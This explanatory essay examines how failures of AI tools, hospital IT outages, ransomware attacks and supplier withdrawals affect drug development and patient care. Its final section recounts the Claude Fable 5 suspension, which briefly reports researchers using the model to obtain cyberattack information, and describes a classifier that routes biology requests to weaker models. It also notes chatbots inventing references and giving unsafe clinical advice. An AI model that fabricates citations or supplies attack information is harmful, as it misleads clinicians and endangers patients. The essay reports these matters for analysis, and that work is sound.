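# When AI Tools Fail in Drug Development and Clinical Care

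## What it means for medicine to depend on AI tools

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is software that learns patterns from data and applies them to a medical task. Predictive AI uses a patient's records or a molecule's structure to calculate a score, such as the chance that the patient will get worse tonight or that the molecule will damage the liver. Generative AI, which includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces new text, images or molecular designs. Hospitals and drug companies have used predictive models for decades. They began using generative tools only in the last few years, but these have spread much faster.

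Both kinds of tool fail when they go offline, when their suppliers change or withdraw them, and when they give wrong answers that look right. The harm depends largely on what the people around the tool can still do without it, which varies considerably between steps of medical work.

### The path of a new drug

Drug developers start by choosing a target, usually a protein whose activity the drug is supposed to change. *AI in drug discovery*, Szalay's essay for the OECD from the early 2020s, describes companies that search genetic databases, cell images, medical records and the scientific literature for candidate proteins. Researchers then want to know the protein's shape, because it determines what can bind to the protein. AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, predicts that shape, and public databases now hold its predictions for all human proteins.

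The next step is to find a molecule that acts on the target. A laboratory can test about a million compounds against a target. Virtual screening, in which software estimates how well each compound would fit, covers a billion on commercial platforms and far more in some companies' private libraries. Researchers have recently begun using language models for this step too. At the June 2026 launch of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic claimed promising drug candidates for nine of 14 protein targets, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. That is the company's own account, and the candidates are still under evaluation.

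Before animal and human studies, toxicity models help chemists drop compounds that look toxic or that the body would break down too fast. By the time Szalay wrote, most drug companies had built such a model into their main pipelines. In clinical trials, software searches health records for patients who meet the entry criteria, and other models are meant to predict who will respond to the drug. Szalay was pessimistic about predicting response, because patients differ and there is almost no training data before the trial. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA's list of authorized AI-powered medical devices quietly grows* reported that the head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has launched internal AI tools intended to shorten scientific review. In manufacturing, image-recognition systems check for cracked vials and malformed tablets. Once a drug is on sale, language software sorts incoming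 reports of side effects.

Good figures on the adoption of AI tools in drug development are scarce. Companies more readily announce what a tool can do than how many of their programmes use it.

### The hospital visit

The numbers for American hospitals are much better. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers collected from 2,203 hospitals between April and October 2025. Of these hospitals, 81% used some AI and 77% used generative AI, and a hospital with any AI reported about nine of the survey's 16 listed uses. The generative share was 31.5% a year earlier, and Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, expected it to reach about half by the end of 2025. Part of the jump may come from a difference in what was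 counted, since the earlier study concerned tools integrated with the electronic health record, which 61% of hospitals had in 2025.

Two surveys from early 2026 were of clinicians instead. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 physicians. Its headline figure of 81% includes 9% who did not know which tools their practice offered, so 72% actually used one. TechTarget's *AI adoption in healthcare moves faster than readiness* reports results from a survey of 202 health professionals by the equipment maker Philips. The table compares the three surveys. In the table, "clinical decision support" means software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a patient.

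| Step of the visit | US hospitals with a tool, 2025: Richwine and colleagues | Physicians using one, 2026: American Medical Association | Health professionals using one, 2026: TechTarget on the Philips survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage and ward monitoring | 70% (risk scores for inpatients) | – | – |
| Imaging | 55% (help in reading scans) | – | – |
| Diagnosis | 54% (clinical decision support) | 17% (assistive diagnosis) | 45% (suggested diagnoses) |
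| Prescribing | 41% (treatment recommendations) | – | 44% (dangerous drug combinations) |
| Notes | 73% (drafts from recorded visits) | 28% (notes, charts and billing codes) | 52% (transcribed notes) |

The columns measure different things. A hospital counts as a user if it has the tool anywhere in the building, and many of the physicians work in small practices outside hospitals, so the figures of 73% and 28% for notes can both be right. The Philips sample is small, and Philips sells medical technology.

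Imaging has by far the most AI tools to choose from. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counted 1,039 imaging tools, nearly 80% of all FDA-authorised AI devices. The market for note-taking tools is more concentrated. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) examined the 2,784 hospitals that use records software from Epic, the largest US supplier. In June 2025, 62.6% of them belonged to health systems that had installed or were installing a note-taking tool, and three products (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80% of the installations.

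Hospital inventories omit some of the AI tools that staff use, and a hospital can hardly prepare to lose a tool it does not know about. In the Philips survey, 72% of professionals said they turn to personal AI tools when their employer's fall short.

### Use and dependence

These figures all measure use, so they provide little information about dependence. Here, a critical workflow is a sequence of work in which a wrong or missing step can harm a patient or derail a drug programme. It depends on an AI tool if the work cannot continue at a safe speed and quality once the tool is gone.

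People can use a tool every day and lose it without much trouble. Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tried an Epic tool that drafted replies to patients' messages. Mint reported in January 2026 that after a few weeks doctors complained that the drafts needed too much rewriting. Mount Sinai paused the tool, but the doctors could still write their own replies.

A clinic comes to depend on an AI note-taker, or scribe, when it fills the time the tool saves with extra appointments. The scribe records the conversation in the examining room and drafts a note, which the doctor reviews before it enters the record. PYMNTS reports that one company, Abridge, handles more than 100 million clinical conversations a year. Cheryl Wilkes, an internist at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, used to spend two to three hours on records after work and now spends half an hour checking the scribe's drafts. If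 she lost the tool, she could type the notes herself, which would add one and a half to two and a half hours of unpleasant work to her evening but leave patients safe. If her clinic had used the saved time to schedule more patients, however, she would no longer have enough time to write all the notes. Some would be late or lack detail, and the next doctor to open the record would have less information than she needed. In the Philips survey, 36% of professionals said that AI had increased the number of patients they could see.

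A sepsis alert uses vital signs and test results to calculate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which hours matter. A nurse may go several shifts without having to act on an alert, but the software keeps scoring patients. Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California score every patient every hour for the risk of deterioration, whether or not sepsis is the cause, and a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* credited the system with saving more than 500 lives a year. No hospital has the staff to calculate those scores by hand. A hospital depends on such a tool if, without it, care would be worse than one would accept from a well-run ward that had never had it. If the standard were care as good as with the tool, hospitals would depend on every useful tool they had. A ward depends on a sepsis alert if its nurses let their own rounds of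 observations and their own rule for calling a doctor lapse when the alert arrived. A ward can also depend on a tool that works poorly. The Epic sepsis model was widely installed, yet outside researchers found that it missed most cases.

Drug teams use protein-structure predictors rarely but find them the hardest AI tools to replace. A team may consult AlphaFold only once, in the first month of a project, but the alternative is to determine the structure in the laboratory, which can take months or years and fails for some proteins. A week's outage would do the team almost no harm, and it would still have any structures it had already downloaded. The loss would matter when the team turned to a new or altered protein whose structure nobody had predicted. A wrong structure can do more harm than a short outage, because the team can waste months building on it. The definition of dependence includes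 how long the work can safely wait, which is hours on the ward and often months in the laboratory.

### Visible and silent failure

Users notice a visible failure at once, such as a frozen screen, an error message or a draft note that never arrives. In a silent failure, the tool keeps running but gives wrong output that looks normal. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, has warned hospitals that AI tools can produce plausible but clinically inappropriate output, and that existing safety reporting may not detect it. Paul Friedman, a cardiologist at the Mayo Clinic, encountered a small example when he asked ChatGPT for published cases of a defibrillator implanted within days of heart surgery. It gave him several convincing references, but a colleague searched for them and found that none existed.

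A made-up reference is at least something one can look up. When a predictive tool goes wrong, no single output need look odd, and the failure appears only in counts. Three measures matter here:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of patients without the condition whom it flags anyway.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who really have the condition.

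Suppose a sepsis alert covers 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis. With a sensitivity of 80% it flags 16 of them and misses four. With a false-positive rate of 10% it also flags 98 of the 980 patients who do not have sepsis. Staff receive 114 alerts, 16 of them correct, so the positive predictive value is 16/114, or 14%. Six alarms in seven are false, though the other two numbers looked respectable. In general, if *p* is the share of patients who have the condition,

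positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

The positive predictive value therefore changes with the ward. In an intensive care unit where 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same alert would be right 80 times and wrong 90 times, which gives a value of 47%.

The tool could also fail silently on the original ward. If the laboratory changes how it reports one blood test and sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%, the alert catches ten of the 20 patients with sepsis instead of 16, so six more go unflagged. Staff receive 108 alerts instead of 114. The number of false alarms varies by more than that by chance from one thousand patients to the next, so staff can't tell from the flow of alerts that sensitivity has fallen.

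### The argument from human oversight

The usual reassurance is that an expert remains in charge. Epic's Seth Hain said of the drafting tool that Mount Sinai paused, "Clinicians have full control of the message that goes to the patient." In the Philips survey, 93% of professionals called a human in the loop essential. Szalay gave a similar reassurance about laboratory work, saying that while AI stays inside research and development, experiments can confirm its predictions before any patient is involved. This reassurance depends on four premises.

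1. The expert notices that the tool has failed.
2. The expert can do the task unaided.
3. The expert has the staff, the time and the information to do it.
4. The expert has the authority to override the tool.

Therefore, the argument concludes, a failure of the tool is tolerable, because a person will take over before it does serious harm.

Staff can make up for a failed AI tool only if they notice the failure, have the skill to work without the tool, have the resources to do so, and have the authority to act on their own judgment. All four conditions must hold on the same ward during the same shift. A radiologist who can read scans without AI markings but has 300 of them waiting has the skill but not the resources. A nurse who is sure that a risk score is wrong lacks only the authority if her hospital will not let her call the intensive care team without a high score. An outage is obvious,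 so the response depends on skill, resources and authority, but these don't help with a silent failure until somebody notices it.

People doubted the second premise long before hospitals used AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of that doubt. It is a psychologist's article on the control of industrial plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge began with engineers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operators keep the jobs that the engineers could not work out how to automate, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

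Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around its target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only monitored a process for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. The operator also has to take over when something is already wrong and the job demands more than ordinary skill. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. They develop working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and whose skills the next generation could not be expected to have.

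Bainbridge also notes that an operator coming on shift needed a quarter to half an hour to get a feel for the state of the plant, and someone summoned by an alarm does not have that time. Automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so Bainbridge insists that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

These arguments come from studies of process control and may not fully apply to physicians. AHRQ nevertheless draws a similar comparison with aviation, noting that many AI tools turn the clinician from decision-maker into supervisor, as autopilots did to pilots in the 1970s and 1980s. Pilots then missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost manual skill, until research, redesign and training reduced these problems. How far the comparison holds for a given AI tool depends partly on how often the tool needs correcting. Bainbridge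 noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their ordinary work, so the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. Similarly, a doctor whose image reader is almost never wrong gets far less practice in overruling it than a doctor who rewrites half of every AI draft gets in writing notes.

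## When hospital systems go down

When a hospital's computers fail, staff know within minutes, so what matters is whether they can keep working without them. Most of the evidence comes from failures in which AI had no known part, because researchers have studied general computer outages in hospitals far more than outages of AI tools.

### What stops, step by step

Suppose a woman with a fever and a racing pulse arrives at an emergency department whose systems failed an hour ago. The doctor cannot open her record, so he learns about her allergies and medicines only if she can name them. He orders blood tests on a paper form instead of on a screen. A porter carries the form and the sample to the laboratory, and someone phones or walks back with the result, which would normally go straight to her record. A scan takes longer too. The scanner may still work, but if the central archive that usually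 supplies images to radiologists' computers is offline, the radiologist may have to walk to the scanner to see the images. No software is checking the woman's pulse and blood results for signs of sepsis, so a nurse has to remember to do it.

*Hacked to Pieces?*, an early version of a ransomware study by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, collects press accounts of hospital system outages. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. When it hit the US chain Universal Health Services in 2020, one employee said that staff had no access to patient files and that doctors could not see X-rays or CT scans. An attack on the University of Vermont Medical Center disabled the technology for giving chemotherapy. In 2022, emergency nurses at a hospital in Washington State reportedly called 911 because they had more patients than they could care for.

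Imaging is especially vulnerable. McGlave and colleagues found that hospitals' outpatient revenue from imaging fell by 44% in the first week of an attack, more than for any other type of service. Ellen Sun, a radiologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, attributed this vulnerability to radiology being mostly digital, in a talk covered by AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026). *Being fully digital*, an account of a Dutch pathology laboratory that began examining tissue slides on screens, notes that pathologists can go back to their microscopes when the system fails, whereas radiologists usually cannot make any diagnoses. Even so, the laboratory's staff felt each breakdown more once they were used to working on screens.

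### Why an AI tool can fail while its model runs

An AI tool usually depends on several of these systems at once. For a sepsis alert to reach a nurse, monitors and the laboratory must send their readings to the patient's record, the tool must fetch them, the model must calculate a score, and the score must reach a screen the nurse can open. If any step fails, the nurse gets no usable alert. The supplier may see nothing wrong, because the model is still running on the supplier's computers and would produce a score if it received data.

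Losing the data that goes into a tool can be worse than losing the score that comes out. If the score cannot reach the screen, the nurse may at least see a blank space or an error. If only the laboratory's results stop arriving, a badly designed tool may keep calculating from yesterday's blood tests and show a reassuring score. The laboratory outage is visible, but nothing alerts the ward that the score is out of date.

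*Radiology IT downtimes are common, but not usually serious* (Yee, 2015) describes interruptions at University Radiology, a New Jersey practice that read about 900,000 studies a year from six hospitals, 10 outpatient centres and some smaller sites. Murray Becker and his colleagues logged every unplanned interruption for a year and found 117, or more than two a week. Software caused 87% of them. Becker said the trouble was mostly one system losing its connection with another, and a restart usually fixed it.

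These interruptions had little effect on the radiologists' work. In 47% of cases they could finish their reports without disruption, in 50% they lost less than an hour, and in only 3%, about four cases in the year, they lost more. The faults themselves usually lasted longer. HealthExec reports a median of 3.5 hours, with 30% lasting more than 12 hours. Yee says that 30% lasted less than 12 hours, which is inconsistent with that median. The radiologists kept working because the practice stored the same data in more than one system, so they could usually get what they needed from another.

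An AI image reader with a single feed would have had no other way to receive images, and might have been cut off for the full 3.5 hours while the radiologists kept working. This is an inference, because the study involved no AI. The study is also more than a decade old, and it measured delays to reports, not whether any patient was worse off.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software, and Windows computers around the world crashed. Technicians could not repair them over the internet and had to go to each machine. No public body tracks which hospital computer systems in the United States are working, so nobody could say at the time how many hospitals had lost which systems.

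In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) identified hospital outages from outside the hospitals, using an existing project that probed their public internet addresses to detect ransomware attacks. Every three hours, their software recorded which addresses answered. They treated a hospital's network as down when the number of answers differed from its average over the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations, which is more than ordinary fluctuation would usually produce. Every two and a half hours, a separate probe tested the connection points that let outside software read a hospital's records through a standard called FHIR.

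Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) showed a disruption. The researchers investigated 1,098 affected services by hand to find out what each was for. They judged that 239 were directly related to patient care, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring fetuses and sending documents between hospitals. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as systems for staff rotas, and 58 supported research, including clinical trial databases. The rest were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Most services came back within six hours, but 8% took more than two days.

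The record connections matter most for AI. Failures of these connections rose from an average of six a day to 128 on the day of the outage. The affected organisations, which ran 299 hospitals, lost their connections for a median of 5.1 hours. An AI tool that read patients' records only through such a connection would have received no records while it was down, even if the tool's own model was working.

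The 34% figure is the share of hospitals with a detectable disruption. An address that stops responding strongly suggests that staff have lost access to the system behind it, but some hospitals may have had a workaround. Nearly all the data came from hospitals that use Epic's records software. The method also detects cloud services poorly, which is a serious gap for anyone studying AI tools that run in the cloud. Tully and colleagues did not measure what happened to patients.

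Recovery also takes longer than the restart times suggest. Two years after the outage, Healthcare Brew reported that clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, had to write on paper while the systems were down, and that the organisation then rushed to update the electronic records. Until someone types in the paper notes, a tool that calculates risk from the electronic record is missing hours of data, and staff are unlikely to suspect its score because the screens are back on.

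### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware keeps hospitals offline for much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint on the CrowdStrike incident, reports an average outage of more than 24 days for hospitals that an attack forces onto backup procedures. Effects on patients are easier to detect in long outages, which provide the best evidence that outages cause deaths.

The published version of *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of attacks on US hospitals to claims records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The early version counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The study looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because the attack could not have affected which of them were admitted. Hospitals under attack turn ambulances away and treat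 a different mix of patients, so simply comparing death rates before and during an attack would be misleading.

That choice created another problem. Patients in hospital on any given day are on average sicker than recent patients who have already left, since sicker people stay longer. The researchers dealt with it by making the same comparison at similar hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked, and subtracting:

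effect of the attack = (death rate of patients in hospital when the attack began − death rate of patients who left before it, at attacked hospitals) − (the same difference at the other hospitals).

Neprash and colleagues estimate in their appendix that ransomware attacks raised the death rate among patients already in hospital by 1.27 percentage points, against an average of 3.74%. That is a relative increase of 34%, or about 13 extra deaths per 1,000 such patients. The increase is 1.40 points, or 38%, when the comparison is with hospitals that were attacked later. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), also reports that the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

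The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. The 1.27-point estimate has a standard error of 0.44, so the data are compatible with an effect of about 0.4 to 2.1 points. Excluding two very large attacks lowers the estimate only to 1.15 points, but it is then no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. In the early version, McGlave and colleagues found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days, so some of the patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after leaving. According to McDill's *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (2026), Neprash is now leading a study of rural hospitals and hospitals that serve many poor patients.

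The early version reports that the number of clinicians providing services at attacked hospitals did not change relative to the others, which bears directly on the assurance that experts will step in. As far as billing records can show, the doctors and nurses were still at work, presumably with the same skills as the week before. They also knew that the systems had failed, but they had lost information and time, and more of their patients died.

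### A blood test that came too late

The clearest individual case comes from London, where on 3 June 2024 a criminal group called Qilin attacked Synnovis, which runs laboratories for the National Health Service (NHS). According to the trade journal HSJ, the laboratories used by two major hospital trusts could not report their results, and the review of patient harm covers three hospital trusts, two mental health trusts and primary care in six London boroughs. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports more than 10,000 disrupted appointments. The Independent reports 2,000 cancelled outpatient appointments, more than 1,000 postponed operations and more than 1,000 delayed cancer treatments.

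In June 2025 King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) called this the first known case of health officials publicly confirming that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death. The hospital has not said that the patient would have lived if the result had come on time.

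A doctor who cannot get a blood result can examine the patient, treat the most likely cause and order the test again, but even an experienced doctor cannot tell how much potassium is in the blood without the test. Losing an AI tool that measures something people cannot would cause the same problem. If a tool that summarises the notes fails, the doctor can still read the notes.

The investigation into the stolen data has gone on much longer than the disruption. *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* (Scroxton, 2026) reported in June 2026 that another trust, in Essex, had confirmed that the attackers took its patients' data.

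### When many hospitals fail together

When a hospital's systems go down, ambulances take patients to other hospitals. McGlave and colleagues found that attacked hospitals received 26% fewer emergency patients by ambulance in the first week. Total emergency visits across the local market stayed the same, so neighbouring hospitals had taken in nearly all the diverted patients.

Those neighbours come under strain. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers two emergency departments near four hospitals that were under attack for a month in 2021. The American Hospital Association (2023) summarised the result as more patients, longer waits and more strokes to treat, and spoke of a "ransomware blast radius". Rahi Abouk, who studied eight attacks on 15 Californian hospitals, told Healthcare Brew (2024) that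 a hospital under attack should warn its neighbours so they can prepare. Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals, but their estimate for the nearest hospitals is too imprecise to rule out an increase of almost one percentage point.

Diverting patients works only if nearby hospitals are still running. In a correlated failure, many hospitals go down at the same time for the same reason, typically because they share a supplier. In a hypothetical city, each of five hospitals loses its systems on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, then on a day when a given hospital is down, the chance that at least one of the other four is also down is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. If all the failures come from one supplier that the five hospitals share, the chance is 100%. Each hospital has the same amount of downtime in both cases, so a manager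 cannot tell from her own hospital's downtime whether the others are likely to fail at the same time.

The number of hospitals affected matters less than whether they are close together. In 2017 the WannaCry attack infected more than 80 NHS hospitals. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that daily admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%, yet total activity across all NHS trusts did not differ significantly from normal. Enough unaffected hospitals remained to make up much of the difference. The Synnovis attack hit fewer organisations, but they were close together and used the same laboratories, so sending a patient from one to another would not have sped up a blood test.

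Lipskiy and Flowerday (2026), in *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure*, extend this argument to AI. When hundreds of hospitals buy a model from one supplier, they get the same software, and often the same alert thresholds and staff instructions. Standardisation makes the tool cheap to install and easy to support, but a fault found in one hospital is probably present in all of them. Lipskiy and Flowerday warn that such a fault may affect many patients before anyone recognises it, will hurt some hospitals' patients more than others', and needs a response that no single hospital can organise.

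Their argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin so far. The paper is a conceptual analysis of two cases, a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays and Epic's sepsis model. In both, the software was running but its output was wrong or poor. Neither case shows an AI supplier's outage spreading across hospitals, though the market for AI note-takers is concentrated enough that this could happen. If a leading product went down or its supplier withdrew it, every hospital using it would lose its note-taker at once.

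### What carries over to AI tools

ECRI, an American non-profit that studies patient safety, ranks health technology hazards each year. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* puts chatbots first for 2026 and poor preparation for "digital darkness" second. ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* defines digital darkness as a sudden loss of access to electronic systems and patient information from a cyberattack, a natural disaster, a supplier's outage or a fault inside the hospital. Healthcare Dive (2026) notes that AI risks ranked first in 2025 and weak governance of AI ranked fifth in 2024. ECRI draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests, but the ranking reflects expert judgement, not a count of injuries.

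The two hazards at the top of the list could easily occur together. A doctor who has lost the hospital's decision support may well have a chatbot on her phone. ECRI's testers asked one chatbot whether they could place an electrode used in electrical surgery over a patient's shoulder blade. It wrongly answered yes, and following that advice would have put the patient at risk of burns. Staff are hurried during an outage and have fewer ways to check such an answer.

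No study appears to have measured what happens to patients when only an AI tool goes down. The ransomware figures cannot be used to estimate this, because the hospitals in that study lost different combinations of records, laboratory results, imaging and other systems, often for weeks, and nobody knows how much of the 34% is due to any one system. The attacks also took place between 2016 and 2021, before hospitals had most of their generative AI tools.

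Some of these mechanisms also apply when AI tools fail. Losing a tool can delay decisions, as when software that moves suspected strokes to the top of a radiologist's list stops working and the scans wait in order of arrival. It can also deprive staff of information, such as an hourly risk score, or force them to rely on paper or memory, which risks mistakes and leaves them with work to catch up on afterwards. The consequences vary widely. Losing an AI scribe is mostly an inconvenience, unless the clinic has come to depend on it.

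For a sepsis or deterioration alert, one can at least estimate the order of magnitude of the deaths an outage would cause. Kaiser Permanente's system is credited with saving 500 lives a year. If those are spread evenly over its 21 hospitals, the system saves about 0.065 lives per hospital per day. A five-hour outage at one hospital would then cause 0.014 deaths on average, or about one death in 70 such outages. A 24-day outage would cause one or two. This assumes that nurses without the alert do as well as they did before it was introduced. If they have let their older checks lapse, there would be more deaths.

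If all 759 hospitals that Tully and colleagues identified had used an equally effective tool from one supplier and had lost it for five hours, the same arithmetic would give about ten deaths, spread across the country among patients who were already seriously ill. Neprash and colleagues needed 278,301 admissions to detect a much larger effect, so no single hospital could detect this one in its own data.

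## When a supplier withdraws, restricts or changes a model

Suppliers sometimes switch models off deliberately, replace them, or stop them from answering certain questions. A user who gets an error message or an odd answer can easily mistake one of these decisions for a technical fault and wait for a repair. Waiting is often reasonable during an outage, when the supplier and the hospital both want the system back, but after a deliberate change nobody is working on a repair.

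### Four events that users may take for an outage

Suppose a drug company uses a language model to sort reports of side effects into serious and minor ones. The company first validated the procedure by running the model on old reports that experts had already sorted, and the model caught 97% of the serious ones. That result holds only for the model version and instructions the company tested. This month the company has 10,000 reports to sort, and something changes after the model has sorted 6,000.

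If the supplier withdraws the model, by its own choice or on a government's order, the company sees an error message and the procedure stops. Staff still have the 6,000 finished results, but they can't rerun those reports if an inspector asks why the model classified one of them as minor. The other 4,000 reports have to go to another model or to human readers.

A planned retirement ends the same way, except that the company has time to finish the batch and test a successor while the old model still runs. That time depends on the supplier publishing a retirement date. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5*, the listing for one model on Amazon's cloud service, gives the end-of-life date as "N/A" and describes the model as a preview. A customer can conclude that Amazon had not scheduled a retirement, but not that the model will still be available next year.

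Rerouting means the supplier sends a request to a different, usually weaker, model than the one the user chose. The user still gets an answer, perhaps with a notice. If a program sends the requests, the notice may end up in a log that nobody reads. All 10,000 reports get sorted, but some of them by a model the company never tested.

Suppliers choose what to reroute by subject, so the errors cluster. Suppose a tenth of a company's reports mention toxins or viruses, and the supplier reroutes those to a second model that misses 10% of serious cases, where the first missed 3%. If serious cases are equally common in both groups, the overall miss rate rises from 3% to 3.7%, which a spot check of the whole batch would be unlikely to detect. Among the rerouted reports, however, the company now misses more than three times as many serious cases as before. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos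 5.1* (2026), a guide from an advisory firm, tells research teams to record the exact model, the time and every switch to a fallback model.

An unannounced update is the hardest of these events to detect. The supplier changes the model, its built-in instructions or its filters but keeps the name. The company sees nothing unusual, but its validation no longer describes the tool it is using, and the last 4,000 reports may have been sorted by a stricter or looser standard than the first 6,000. If the new version is worse at the task, the update causes a silent failure.

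### The Claude Fable 5 suspension

The best-documented withdrawal so far involved Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic also gave a small group of organisations the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. That group included selected biology researchers, according to HLTH (2026), a health-industry events company.

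Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. The directive required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. A supplier cannot block only foreign nationals if it does not know its users' nationalities. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig therefore advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality.

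The dispute was about cybersecurity, not medicine. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to get information on carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

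On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, once Anthropic had added new safeguards. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's platforms on 1 July, and customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud regained access slightly later. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 came back first for approved US organisations, while talks about wider access continued.

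The evidence doesn't suggest that losing Fable 5 for 18 days was a disaster for medical research, although the loss was closer in length to the 24-day average for a hospital hit by ransomware than to the few hours that most services were down after the CrowdStrike update. Fable 5 had been public for three days, which is too short for a drug company to validate a model and build a procedure around it. It also sent most biology questions to a weaker model, so few drug researchers could have been using its full abilities. Anthropic's other models kept running throughout, and Claude Science, a workbench for researchers that the company launched at about the time of Fable's return, ran on them.

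Neither Anthropic's statement nor HLTH's coverage for the health industry mentions a laboratory or hospital whose work suffered. The biology researchers who had just received Mythos 5 were the most likely to have been affected, but no public account describes what they were doing with it.

The case does show that access can end quickly, for reasons that a hospital or laboratory can neither foresee nor influence. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time that government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would have been more disruptive. Access can also end for only some customers. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", after which the Defense Department and its partners could no longer use the company's products.

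Days after Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it had become worse, refusing basic biology questions and restricting coding work more than before. Anthropic confirmed that some routine coding tasks would now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The biology complaint is harder to assess because Fable 5 had blocked most biology since its launch, and some users may not have noticed during its first three days. Users who had saved their questions and answers from June could have checked by asking the same questions again and comparing the answers.

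### How a biology question reaches a weaker model

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how a classifier, a smaller AI system trained to recognise certain content, checks both what the user asks and what Fable 5 produces. If the classifier detects a biology task that Anthropic has decided to restrict, the system sends the request to a less capable model. That model was Opus 4.8 in June and the newer Opus 5 by August. A laboratory that had tested the June fallback would have had to test again by August, even if it had never changed its own choice of model.

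The classifier learns from a written set of rules that separates allowed from restricted content. Anthropic wants it to catch clearly harmful requests and also "dual-use" ones, which could help someone make either a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic also adds a safety margin, which covers requests that are very probably harmless but resemble the restricted ones. At launch the margin was so wide that the classifier blocked almost all biology requests.

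Anthropic knew that this would produce many false positives, but accepted them because it is often impossible to tell the purpose of a biology question from the question itself. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning an attack can present the work as such research, and Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give that person abilities not available elsewhere. The company could have held the model back until it had a more precise classifier, but it estimated that this would have delayed access by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

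One can write the argument as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance that a request is dangerous, *L* the expected extra harm if the stronger model answers a dangerous request, and *c* the cost of sending a harmless request to the weaker one. Rerouting is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

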